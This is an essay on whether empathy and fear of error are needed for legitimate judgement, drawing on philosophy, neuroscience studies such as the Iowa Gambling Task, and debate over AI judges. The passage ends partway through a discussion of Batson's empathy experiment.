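# Whether empathy and fear of error are necessary for legitimate judgement

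## What is claimed about feeling, error and legitimate judgement?

A judgement here is a decision about a particular person that binds the people concerned whether or not they agree with it, such as a jury convicting someone, a family court taking a child into care, or a judge ordering a car dealer to pay a buyer back. Philosophers, lawyers and judges disagree about what gives anyone the right to make such decisions, including whether feeling is necessary. Some hold that a judgement is legitimate only if whoever makes it can feel how serious it is and fear getting it wrong. Others answer that these feelings produce bias, inconsistency and defensive decisions, and that a decision-maker without them could be fairer.

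Whether legitimate judgement requires empathy and fear of error made little practical difference while every judge was human. It may matter now, though no court has yet made the question unavoidable. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in courts internationally, reports no country in which AI has replaced human judges. Even Estonia's system assists judges by reducing their workload. So far, people are debating AI judges, meaning systems that decide cases themselves, before they are in use.

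### An uneasy juror and a debating speech

In May 2026, Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, argued for the role of feeling in judgement in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for a general audience. She uses the January 2026 film *Mercy* as a contrast. In the film, an AI called Judge Maddox tries and executes defendants within 90 minutes, and the accused, a police officer, must lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92% or die.

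Chakravarti objects to the score itself. She argues that weighing evidence is hard emotionally as well as intellectually, and that the gravity of possibly hurting an innocent person is an essential part of judgement. Jurors think about the victim and the consequences of the verdict, and they imagine themselves in the defendant's place, so they naturally have doubts. An AI tool quantifies uncertainty, but jurors have to consider what kind of doubt they have, and whether it means that they should keep talking or that the evidence falls short. Two jurors who are both 90% sure should respond differently if one doubts because a witness's story needs another look and the other because nobody will ever know more than they do now.

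She connects unease to legitimacy through responsibility. A jury has to take responsibility for its decision, and a verdict "symbolizes willingness to bear accountability for imposing a punishment". (She also draws on the legal scholar James Q. Whitman, who traced reasonable doubt back to medieval Christians' fear of judging.) She offers no evidence that uneasy jurors convict fewer innocent people, but most of her argument doesn't require it because it describes what a verdict is. However, she also writes that wrestling with doubt is a way for jurors to remember their responsibility, which is a psychological claim that could be false.

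The reply comes from Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), an edited version of the opening speech for that motion in a debate at a conference held by Matrix, a London barristers' chambers. It appeared on a media-law blog in November. The byline jokingly credits "Claude", the name of Anthropic's AI model, "as told to" Zoe McCallum, who practises at Matrix. According to a note, the views are not necessarily either author's own. The speech is therefore a good source for the arguments on this side but poor evidence of what anyone believes.

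To the objection that AI systems hallucinate, or make things up, the speaker replies that juries do too, and "we just call it 'the verdict'". To the objection that they are biased, the speaker points to the makeup of the bench, where 1.6% of judges are Black, up from 1.4% ten years earlier, and 70% are former barristers. The speaker then claims four advantages for an AI judge. Having learned from every recorded case, it would be more consistent; it might assess witnesses better than a human who watches their faces; its reasons might match its actual processing more closely than a written judgment matches a judge's thinking; and it could work through a Crown Court backlog of 80,000 cases. As evidence of human frailty, the speaker cites a famous study of parole decisions before and after lunch, which is described as contested in a footnote to the speech.

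Some of these advantages are weaker than they sound. The diversity figures show who sits on the bench but not how they decide, and a consistent judge can be consistently wrong. More importantly, the speaker never mentions empathy or remorse, so Chakravarti could grant all four advantages and keep her argument intact. Stephen Downes (2026) noticed something close to this in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a short comment posted the next day under the same title as the speech. He wrote that being judged by a machine still doesn't feel right, and that the speaker had missed this. He then asked whether the feeling is just one more human bias. His answer is that people can sense countless variations in each other's conduct that they cannot name, because they have 86 billion neurons, and that AI systems are "still toys" in comparison. This defends human judges by their capacity, so it holds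 only as long as machines lack that capacity.

### Legitimacy, accuracy and acceptance

Legitimacy here means the right to make a binding decision about someone, so that they have reason to accept it even if they dislike the result. Perceived legitimacy is whether people regard a decision or decision-maker as entitled to bind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) likewise distinguishes a normative concept of legitimacy from a descriptive one. It credits the sociologist Max Weber with the most influential descriptive account, on which a regime is legitimate if its people believe in it. Accuracy is separate from both and means whether the decision was correct.

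A case from Virginia shows that feeling, error and legitimate judgement can occur separately. Judge James Michael Shull twice tossed a coin in open court to settle a dispute between two parents over who should have the better share of a holiday visit with their children. Justice Barbara Milano Keenan (2007), in *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull*, recorded his defence that he had wanted to push the parents into settling the matter themselves and that neither had objected. He later conceded that the toss was wrong. The ABA Journal's *VA Judge Removed for Thigh Inspection, Coin Flip* reported that the state's Supreme Court removed him from office. His more serious misconduct was in another case, where he had directed a woman to lower her trousers in the courtroom so that he could inspect a wound.

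The coin may well have landed on the better arrangement for the children. Neither bias towards a parent nor fatigue could affect the toss, and if Shull's account is right, the parents went along with it. None of that gave them a reason to treat the result as a decision about their family. But the toss involved neither feeling nor reasons, so we can't conclude from it that the lack of feeling was the fault. A judge who felt nothing but explained why one parent should have the children at Christmas would have corrected a good part of the fault, and we can't tell from this case whether anything would still be missing.

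*Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on three focus groups with 12 serving UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. On taking children away from their families, one participant said that "it doesn't matter whether the AI would do it better", because people want a human being to make that decision as a matter of principle. On this view, the decision's legitimacy doesn't depend on its accuracy. Yet the judges could also imagine society accepting AI in this role after 15 years in which it decided everything else, and one called it "a moving picture". A principle that would lapse once people got used to the alternative looks more like a description of perceived legitimacy than of legitimacy itself. Twelve volunteers, nearly all from the senior courts, can't settle which it was, but the two are often confused.

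Much of the dispute over unfeeling judges repeats an older one about how far accuracy counts towards legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. If this applies to courts, a more accurate AI judge has a strong claim to bind people, whether or not it feels anything. Philip Pettit holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes its order in the wrong way, however just that order is. On a view like this, how a judge decides matters separately from how accurate the decision is, and feeling could be part of that process.

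### Which feelings?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* distinguishes several states that the word "empathy" covers and that often occur together. Suppose a judge is about to imprison the mother of a small child. A judge who feels some of the mother's dread, and knows that the dread is hers, has affective empathy. Perspective-taking is working out how the sentence looks to her, which the judge can do with or without sharing her feeling. Compassion is concern for her because something terrible is happening to her. It need not match what she feels, and *Empathy* allows that a detached recognition of someone's suffering might be enough to prompt it. The judge may also find the hearing upsetting and want it to be over, which psychologists call personal distress. Another person's trouble causes this distress, but it is focused on oneself, and people overwhelmed by empathy can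 fall into it and become too upset to help anyone.

The distinctions matter because people who argue that judges need feeling tend to show that one of these states is necessary and then conclude that all of them are. If a judge needs to understand the mother's situation, perspective-taking is enough, and it involves the least feeling of the states listed.

Fear of error divides in a similar way. A judge may fear for the person a mistake would harm, or may fear the consequences for themselves, such as a reversal on appeal, bad press or a guilty conscience. The two can look identical from outside, since both make the judge reread the file. They lead to different decisions when the safest choice for the judge is not the best one for the person judged. In a bail hearing, for example, releasing a defendant who then commits a violent crime causes a scandal, while keeping one in jail for months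 without need usually doesn't. Chakravarti plainly means fear for the other person, while critics who blame fear for defensive decisions mostly mean the self-protective kind.

### What feelings are supposed to contribute

Defenders of feeling say it contributes to judgement in five ways, and they often make these claims together. The claims need to be assessed separately because an argument against one may not refute the others.

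One claim is that judges need to notice what matters. Janna van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, builds on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch to argue that judging depends on moral perception, the ability to see a defendant as a particular person with a life of their own. One of the UK judges similarly said that when logic drives you to a result that looks wrong, "something's gone badly wrong", and the job is to see it. Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes had already made a similar argument against AI judges in 2018. As a later paper, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, summarises it, a judge without empathy could not respond as well to the emotions underlying a case. Van Grunsven acknowledges that people fail at moral perception all the time, and fail more with autistic, disabled, Black or trans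 people. The argument therefore supports a capacity that humans have but use unevenly.

Feelings may also make the decider take care. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) imagines a man, Adam, who must decide whether doctors should go on treating his comatose father. Adam asks an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps easily. Sparrow argues that Adam has behaved badly even if the advice was excellent, because anyone who faces a moral dilemma has a duty to take it seriously. Nobody would criticise a man in this way for using an app to work out compound interest. The example is persuasive about Adam, who is the patient's son, but it is less clear whether a judge who is a stranger to the litigant owes them the same kind of seriousness, or only thoroughness.

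Sparrow applies the same story to accountability, saying that if Adam later thinks the choice was wrong, he will feel remorse for his own decision and not for the app's deliberations. Remorse is the pained recognition of having wronged someone, not just regret that something bad happened. It is easy to confuse with answerability, which is being obliged and able to give reasons for a decision to those entitled to ask. A UK judge told Solovey and colleagues that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name", and the conclusion drawn was that they must check everything. *AI useful to courts but must never replace human judges*, an opinion piece in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, gives the popular version of this view, that a judge signs a ruling and stands behind it. Signing and checking are part of answerability, and neither obviously requires the judge to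 feel pain.

The claim about equal standing is of a different kind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect the usual defence of human judges, that they catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin" as the technology improves. They want a defence that would hold even if machines got better results, and they find it in role-reversibility, the condition that whoever judges could in turn be judged in the same way. A juror could one day be a defendant, which makes the two equals as citizens of a democracy. They write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Strictly, this condition is about vulnerability and involves feeling only indirectly. In a passage quoted by a reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, they add that deciders need role-reversibility to take the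 process seriously and respect its gravity for those affected. This is the claim about care again, and whether exposure to judgement makes people careful is a question of fact.

The last claim is that a human judge helps people accept the outcome. Participants in two of the three UK focus groups spoke of catharsis. They said that people take comfort from seeing a human face and being listened to by a person, and that the loser can then say the hearing was fair and move on. As it stands, this argument concerns perceived legitimacy and depends on what litigants believe about the judge, so a judge who is bored but polite might help them accept the outcome as well as one who is moved by their case.

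### What "necessary" would mean

A trait can be useful without being necessary. A judge with an excellent memory will follow a three-week trial better than a forgetful one, and a court would be right to want such judges. But a forgetful judge who takes full notes and rereads the transcript can reach an equally legitimate judgement. Comparing judges with good and poor memories can therefore show that memory helps, but not that it is necessary, because notes and a transcript can replace it. Similarly, evidence that empathetic judges do better on average, if there were any, would show only that empathy helps.

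If feeling is a means to something else, such as care, another means might replace it. Chakravarti's claim that unease is part of judgement is meant to avoid this problem. If feeling is part of what makes a verdict legitimate, a substitute that produced identical verdicts would still lack something legitimacy requires. This is a much stronger claim than that feeling is a useful means, and no statistics about outcomes could establish or refute it.

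Feeling might also be necessary for some judgements but not others. One UK judge was relaxed about a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see any role for AI in deciding whether somebody goes to prison or loses their children. Chakravarti, too, writes about criminal punishment. Someone who holds that feeling is needed only in grave cases has given up the claim that judgement as such requires it, and needs to explain why decisions about punishment or the loss of a child do. Severity alone may not be the reason, since a civil judgment can ruin a person as thoroughly as a short prison sentence.

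If everyone who decides must feel the weight of the decision, a conviction by eleven troubled jurors and one indifferent one is defective, and nobody knows how many such convictions there are because courts do not inspect jurors' feelings. A milder version of this requirement is that someone in the institution, such as an appeal judge or the official who signs off, can feel that weight. Estonia's payment orders would formally meet it, since software prepares them and, according to The Standard, a human validates them. The milder version is easier to believe, but it allows the decision to be worked out by something that feels nothing.

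Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that a condition can be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges, because it serves further ends that an AI might achieve in another way. The argument was aimed at role-reversibility, but it applies more widely. Human judges may need to be open to judgement themselves because people with power over others otherwise grow careless or arrogant. A system with no such tendency would not need that safeguard. If the same is true of fear and empathy, proving that human judges need them would not show that AI judges do. To show that, one would have to name an end that only a judge with feelings could serve.

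## Can anyone judge well without feeling?

Feeling might be necessary just to get decisions right. If people who feel very little can't see what is wrong with a cruel act, or can't bring themselves to choose between two parents, then they shouldn't be judges, whatever else legitimacy requires. An old and influential view in law is nearly the opposite, that a judge decides well by keeping feeling out.

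### The dispassionate ideal

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave this view its classic form in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651; online at Renascence Editions). He lists four things that make a good judge: a right understanding of equity; contempt for unnecessary riches and promotion; the ability "in judgement to divest himself of all fear, anger, hatred, love, and compassion"; and patience, attention and a good memory in hearing the case.

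Hobbes lists both fear and compassion among the passions that judges should be able to put aside while they judge. He did not object to fear in general, and in the next chapter he calls it the passion that least inclines people to break the law. He lists attention separately, so he evidently thought a judge could be careful without feeling fear or compassion. He still considered care a duty, and writes that judges who refuse to hear the evidence are unjust even if their sentence happens to be just. But for Hobbes the sentence binds because the judge gives it with the sovereign's authority, and the judge's feelings do not make it more binding.

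In *From Kant’s Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, an English extract from his 1785 book, Immanuel Kant gives a deeper reason to think that a cold person could judge well. He imagines a philanthropist who enjoys helping people until his own grief wipes out his sympathy. The man keeps helping out of duty, and Kant says his actions have genuine moral worth only then. Kant also describes an upright man, cold by temperament, who can find in himself a far higher worth than good nature could give him.

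This argument is about the merit of the person who acts, and a judge who spares a defendant out of pity may still have reached the right sentence. But its premise, that duty can move someone whom sympathy does not, applies to courts too. Kant also held that moral law applies to all rational beings, not only humans, so his view doesn't restrict good judgement to creatures with our emotions. He didn't admire coolness for its own sake, though, and thought it makes a villain more dangerous and more abominable. Even his cold philanthropist acts from respect for the law, and Kant describes this respect in a footnote as a feeling that reason produces by itself.

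The ideal of judging without feeling is still in use. At her Senate confirmation hearing in 2009, US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that judges "apply law to facts" and "don't apply feelings to facts".

### Judgement as sentiment

In *From Hume’s Treatise of Human Nature, Book III, Part I*, David Hume argues that without feeling there would be no moral judgements. He says that morality moves people to act and reason alone never does, so moral distinctions can't come from reason alone. He gives the example of an oak sapling that grows until it overtops and kills its parent tree. If we found guilt by reasoning about how things are related, we would find the sapling guilty of parricide, since it destroyed the tree that produced it, but nobody blames it. Hume concludes that the guilt lies in the disapproval we feel when we contemplate a murder, and that morality is "more properly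 felt than judged of".

Hume's sapling example is weaker than he thought. He dismisses the reply that a murderer has a will and a sapling has none, saying that the will only causes the act and doesn't change the relations involved. Any criminal lawyer would answer that intention separates murder from an accident. But this only partly defends reason, because one can still ask why intending a death should matter, and Hume would again answer that people feel it does.

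Hume saw that uncorrected sympathy is a bad guide, since people sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers and more with their countrymen than with foreigners. His remedy is to judge from "steady and general points of view". We may feel more affection for a diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus in a history book, yet we don't call the servant more admirable. He writes that experience teaches us to correct our feelings, or at least our language when the feelings won't change. This is a large concession, because a judge who still likes the charming litigant but rules for the other one has corrected only the language, and the verdict is just as good.

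The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that scholars disagree heatedly about what Hume's main theses mean, and that he counts justice among the "artificial" virtues, which depend on human arrangements. Hume thought that people approve of justice because they sympathise with the public good. On this view, someone must have felt something for there to be rules worth having, but it doesn't follow that a judge must feel it again each time he or she applies a rule about unpaid rent.

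In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Adam Smith combined feeling and impartiality in his account of moral judgement. He writes that when he examines his own conduct, he divides himself into two persons, one who acts and one who watches and judges. The judge is the impartial spectator, an imagined onlooker with no stake in the matter. The spectator imagines himself in the position of the person who acted, then approves if he can share that person's motives and condemns if he cannot.

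Smith also describes a fear of error that doesn't fit neatly into either of the usual types. People dread blame, but they separately dread being blameworthy, which means having done something that deserves blame even if nobody ever finds out. The first dread makes people want to appear fit for society, and the second makes them "anxious to be really fit". A judge who fears only blame can find relief in a decision that looks defensible, but this doesn't help a judge who fears deserving blame, because such a decision can still be wrong. This second fear needn't lead to defensive decisions, even though it is about oneself.

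### Filtering emotion instead of removing it

The law professor Terry Maroney wants judges to control their emotions without getting rid of them. In *The Persistent Cultural Script of Judicial Dispassion* (2011), she argues that the ideal of the dispassionate judge is wrong about human nature, because emotion does not always lead to bias and irrationality. In a companion article, *Emotional Regulation and Judicial Behavior*, she complains that judges in legal culture are expected to put emotion aside but never told how. In *anger management* (2013), a Vanderbilt University profile of her work on judges' anger, she calls the emotionless judge "a dangerous myth". She thinks anger can help or harm a judge depending on how the judge handles it.

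If Maroney is right, human judges who believe they feel nothing are mistaken, and are probably worse at noticing when they are deciding a case out of anger. That is a good reason not to ask humans for dispassion, but it doesn't show that anything would be wrong with a judge who really was dispassionate.

In *Emotion in the Language of Judging*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1996) makes the stronger claim. Following Aristotle, she holds that emotions contain beliefs and are not mindless surges. To pity someone, you have to believe that they have suffered something serious and that it wasn't entirely their own fault. Emotions, like beliefs, can therefore be well or badly founded. Her model of a judge is Smith's spectator, whom she calls "judicious". The judge's emotions must rest on a true view of the facts, and they must be a spectator's emotions, free of anything that comes from the judge's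 own interests and plans.

Sharing a person's feelings would not be enough to pass the first filter. Nussbaum takes from Smith the case of someone who has lost their reason in an accident and is now as contented as a small child. Anyone who shared that person's feelings would feel contented too, but the spectator sees a calamity. Nussbaum also allows that a judge's sympathy can look unfiltered. Her example is Justice Harry Blackmun's "Poor Joshua!", from his dissent when the US Supreme Court rejected a claim against social workers who had failed to protect a boy from his father's beatings. She suspects it would be unfair to Blackmun to read this as a mere outburst, but she sees how someone could.

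She concludes that sympathy filtered in this way is "not only acceptable, but actually essential to public judgment". The first half is convincing, since it is hard to see what Hobbes could have against an emotion that fits the evidence and contains no self-interest. She offers much less support for the second half, mainly that it is difficult to imagine public reasoning being complete without such emotion. The filters also weaken her case, because a judge who can check a feeling against the evidence already has a standard that doesn't depend on the feeling. The feeling may have made the judge look twice at Joshua's file, but then it is useful for noticing things, and a sufficiently thorough reader might notice them anyway.

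Smith is also an awkward ally here. Reviewing Nussbaum's *Poetic Justice* in the London Review of Books, David Bromwich found "more wit than sense" in her choice of him. Smith compared the rules of justice to the rules of grammar because both are precise, and he thought the rules of the other virtues were loose by comparison, so someone who wanted a judge to work by rule could quote him too.

### Gambling without a warning

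Perhaps neurologists can show that judging requires emotion, which Nussbaum can't show by argument alone. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes with a brain tumour. Elliot kept his intelligence and memory, and he did well on tests of moral reasoning. But he felt very little, and his life fell apart through a series of bad business and personal decisions. In the laboratory, he could list many sensible ways to handle a social problem, and then remarked, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

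Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, and the brain associates that reaction with the choice. The next time the person considers that choice, a faint version of the reaction returns before they have worked anything out, and marks the option as bad. The person then has fewer options to reason about. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is behind the forehead and above the eyes, helps put these signals together, and it was part of the area damaged in Elliot's brain.

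Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues built the Iowa Gambling Task to test the idea. As *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes it, a player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, and some also carry a loss. The payoffs, which *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out card by card, come to this for each ten cards:

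| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players are drawn to A and B at first and gradually move to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, the patients reacted to wins and losses after they happened but didn't develop the reaction that healthy players show before reaching for a card from a bad deck. In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players began to favor the good decks before they could say why, while some of the patients could say which decks were bad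 and still chose them.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that the healthy players knew more than Bechara's team had thought. Bechara's team had asked vague, open questions about what players knew and felt. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes the questionnaire that Maia and McClelland used instead, in which players rated each deck, gave reasons, and estimated its average result and how many losses to expect in ten cards. With these questions, they found that players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so there was no need to suppose that a bodily hunch had guided them first.

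*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports defenders' reply that somatic markers need not be unconscious and were never meant to replace reasoning. That seems a fair account of what Damasio claimed, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a feeling that arrives together with knowledge may contribute nothing. The patients who knew and still chose badly are better evidence for him, but Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered another explanation in 2005. In the original order of the cards, decks A and B begin with wins, so players have to unlearn a good first impression. When Fellows and Farah moved the losses nearer the start, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people, so the patients' difficulty may have been in revising that first impression.

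Among healthy people, the bodily signal only weakly predicts how well someone plays. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) reviewed 20 studies with 1,364 participants. Across the 15 studies they could combine, stronger reactions before a choice correlated with better play at .22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between players. The difference in reaction between good and bad decks was even smaller, and they thought it likely that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, goes further and argues that bodily feedback has no important role in producing emotions.

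Even if Damasio is right about gambling, a courtroom differs from the card table in important ways. The player wins or loses their own money, so the skin response looks more like self-protective fear than concern for anybody else. The player also sees the result of every card within seconds, whereas a judge who convicts an innocent person usually never learns of the mistake and so can't develop a warning reaction to it. Elliot couldn't settle on an option, but courts already have a rule for evenly balanced cases, which is that the party with the burden of proof loses. That rule would be a poor guide to everyday life, but it lets a judge reach a decision, and it works equally well whether or not the judge is troubled by the case.

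### Smothering the baby

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave moral problems to six people with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, to healthy people, and to patients with brain damage elsewhere. The groups answered most of the problems alike. For example, everyone rejected abandoning a baby just to avoid the burden of looking after it. But when a person could save several lives only by doing something horrible to somebody directly, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find everyone in hiding, the patients with ventromedial damage were much more willing to say that it was acceptable.

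It is tempting to read this as proof that people with blunted emotions judge badly, but that assumes that smothering the baby is wrong. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, could say that the patients saw the answer more clearly than the rest of us. What the experiment does establish is that emotion affects which considerations win when they conflict, at least in six people, and that a good deal of ordinary moral judgement survives when emotion is badly damaged. (The same patients weren't simply calm, either. People with this kind of damage are often irritable, and Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found in another experiment that they rejected unfair offers of money more often than healthy people did.)

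The disagreement may matter less to a court than to a philosopher. English courts have refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder since an 1884 case in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten their cabin boy. A judge who knows that rule will convict whether or not the killing feels horrible. The patients' difference would show where the law leaves the judge a choice, as it often does in sentencing.

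A 1999 study by Steven Anderson, with Bechara and Damasio, also supports the defenders of emotion. It described two adults whose prefrontal damage dated from before they were 16 months old. They behaved badly and, unlike Elliot, also reasoned poorly about moral problems. Two cases are very few, but the contrast suggests that people may need emotion to learn what matters, and may then keep much of that knowledge if they lose the emotion.

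### Psychopathy and autism

Psychopaths seem like the natural test of whether someone can know right from wrong without affective empathy. Psychologists diagnose psychopathy partly by callousness and lack of remorse, so if psychopaths can't recognise a moral wrong, the missing feelings are an obvious possible cause.

James Blair (1995), in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality*, compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He told them about children who hurt someone, damaged something, or merely broke a convention, for example by talking in class. He then asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Even small children say that hitting would still be wrong and talking would be fine. The psychopaths didn't make this distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did when they explained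 their answers.

Blair had expected the psychopaths in his study to treat hitting as if it were merely against the rules. Instead, they treated talking in class as if it were as wrong as hitting. He thought they wanted to show that they had learned their lesson. That is plausible for people who would like to be released, but it means the test may have measured how they wished to appear.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 prisoners that other people considered half of the acts on a list wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to pick out that half. This meant that prisoners could no longer make themselves look good by calling everything wrong. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, though some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The researchers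 concluded only that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Their larger sample and better method make this the more trustworthy of the two studies. It also has a gap, because a prisoner could succeed by knowing what other people think without agreeing with them. That knowledge might be enough for a judge, since judges often have to apply standards they wouldn't have chosen. The main worry about a psychopathic judge is that they would know the right answer and not care about giving it.

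Caring, in turn, may not depend on empathy. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued this in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) by comparing psychopaths with autistic people, since psychologists had described both groups as lacking empathy. Yet many autistic people care strongly about doing the right thing, and some work out explicit rules for treating others well because they can't rely on intuition. If both groups lack empathy but only psychopaths lack moral concern, then a lack of empathy can't be all that is wrong with psychopaths. Kennett thinks they lack a concern to act on reasons, including the reasons that other people's interests give them. She takes this to support Kant over Hume.

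The argument is vulnerable in its account of what autistic people lack. Researchers most often report difficulty with perspective-taking. Many autistic people are upset by another person's distress once they know of it, and some reject outright the description of themselves as unempathetic. Psychopaths tend to have the opposite profile, good at reading people but unmoved by them. In 1996 Blair found that autistic children distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, including children who failed tests of understanding other people's beliefs. This fits his theory that what matters is distress at others' distress. The philosopher Victoria McGeer replied to Kennett that the people Kennett describes care passionately about order and about things making sense, so feeling moves them too.

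Kennett's argument therefore refutes the claim that moral agents need strong, intuitive empathy, but it leaves open whether they could do without any feeling. It also suggests that a judge who can't read a defendant's face might instead ask what prison would mean for the defendant's children. Hearings exist partly so that people can answer such questions.

### From human brains to other deciders

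All of this evidence comes from humans, mostly those with some impairment. A car whose power steering fails is harder to turn than a car built without it, because the rest of its steering was designed to work with power assistance. Similarly, a person who loses part of an emotional brain may decide worse than something that never used emotion to decide. Damasio's patients show at most how humans reach decisions. They don't show whether something else could do the work of emotion by other means, or have emotions of its own.

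Several writers on AI apply claims about human judgement directly to machines. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, argue that moral decisions require empathy and that machines are "by default" psychopaths. But the crucial minimum they set is accurately understanding how an action will affect someone's emotional state, which is perspective-taking, an ability psychopaths often have. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, proposes using an AI system as a second spectator to check our own judgements. He also wants it to understand emotions, because he thinks following rules would not be enough.

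The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who were among the founders of research on ethical machines, think these machines are better off without emotion. In *Machine Ethics: Creating an Ethical Intelligent Agent* (2007), they wrote that emotions carry people away until they can no longer follow their own principles. A machine would have to take people's suffering into account, but in their view it could do so without suffering itself. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), written with Poulsen, Byford and other machine ethicists, they describe ethical machines as lacking the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They call this "a good feature" because they don't want machines to be able to act unethically, and they want the blame for any harm to fall on the machines' designers and builders.

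The Andersons are right that fear and anger can stop someone from following a principle. Their case is strongest where people agree on the principle and the danger is that a tired or angry human won't apply it. They say that humans may need to stay involved where people disagree about the ethics. Decent people disagree about how long to imprison the mother of a small child, so even the Andersons might not want to leave that decision to a machine.

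## Do empathy and mood make decisions fairer or less fair?

Human judges have feelings, so it matters how those feelings affect their decisions. Courts should want more empathy if it helps judges see cases accurately, but less if it biases them towards whoever is easiest to feel for. In the second case, an AI judge without empathy would have a real advantage. Researchers have studied this through experiments on students, hypothetical cases given to sitting judges, and court records. They haven't all studied the same feeling, though, and it is easy to credit empathy with effects that have other causes.

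### Bloom's spotlight

The psychologist Paul Bloom has made the best-known case against empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2014), he criticises affective empathy but mostly doesn't criticise perspective-taking. The reviewer of his later book, in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Against Empathy*, objects that the two aren't always easy to tell apart in his account. Bloom also denies that moral judgement needs empathy. In a 2016 Carnegie Council talk, *Against Empathy*, he pointed out that people think it wrong to cheat on their taxes even though they can't name a victim to feel for.

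Bloom (2017), in *Is empathy overrated?*, compares empathy to a spotlight that directs attention and aid. He objects that nobody can empathise with everyone, so people choose, and they favour those who are near, who resemble them or whom they can picture. Malik (2017), in *A world with too little empathy or too much*, quotes him as saying that these reactions "reflect prior bias". In a talk that the blog Decoherency (2018) reproduces, Bloom cites the psychologist Paul Slovic's observation that American networks gave one missing teenager, Natalee Holloway, 18 times as much coverage as the crisis in Darfur.

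The point about people one can picture goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Bloom quotes in Isegoria's *The Case Against Empathy* (2013). Schelling observed that many people will send small donations for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation to live until Christmas. If they hear instead that hospitals will get worse without a sales tax, and that a few more patients will die, hardly anyone will give money. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found much the same in the laboratory. People offered about as much to save one sick child as to save eight, but far more once they had seen a single child's name, age and picture.

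Empathy can also make people harsher. Bloom (2015) writes in *The Dark Side of Empathy* that outrage on behalf of victims drives some of our strongest desires to punish, and he links this to the many American statutes named after dead girls, such as Megan's Law. A judge may well feel more for the victim than for the defendant, though people who want judges to have empathy usually imagine it helping the defendant.

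Most of Bloom's examples come from charity and politics, where people see one person in need and know the others only as statistics. A trial is different because both sides are identifiable people, often with lawyers, and a judge who feels for a tenant still has to listen to the landlord. His argument applies better to people outside the courtroom, such as later defendants bound by the ruling as a precedent, or someone a released prisoner might hurt.

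### Moving a child up the list

In the better-known of two experiments reported in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995), students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a waiting list for a drug that couldn't cure her but would make her life more comfortable. (Sheri was fictional, but the students didn't know that.) The experimenters told some students to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Then they offered each student the chance to move her into the group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a better claim. About a third of those who had listened objectively moved her, compared with about three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

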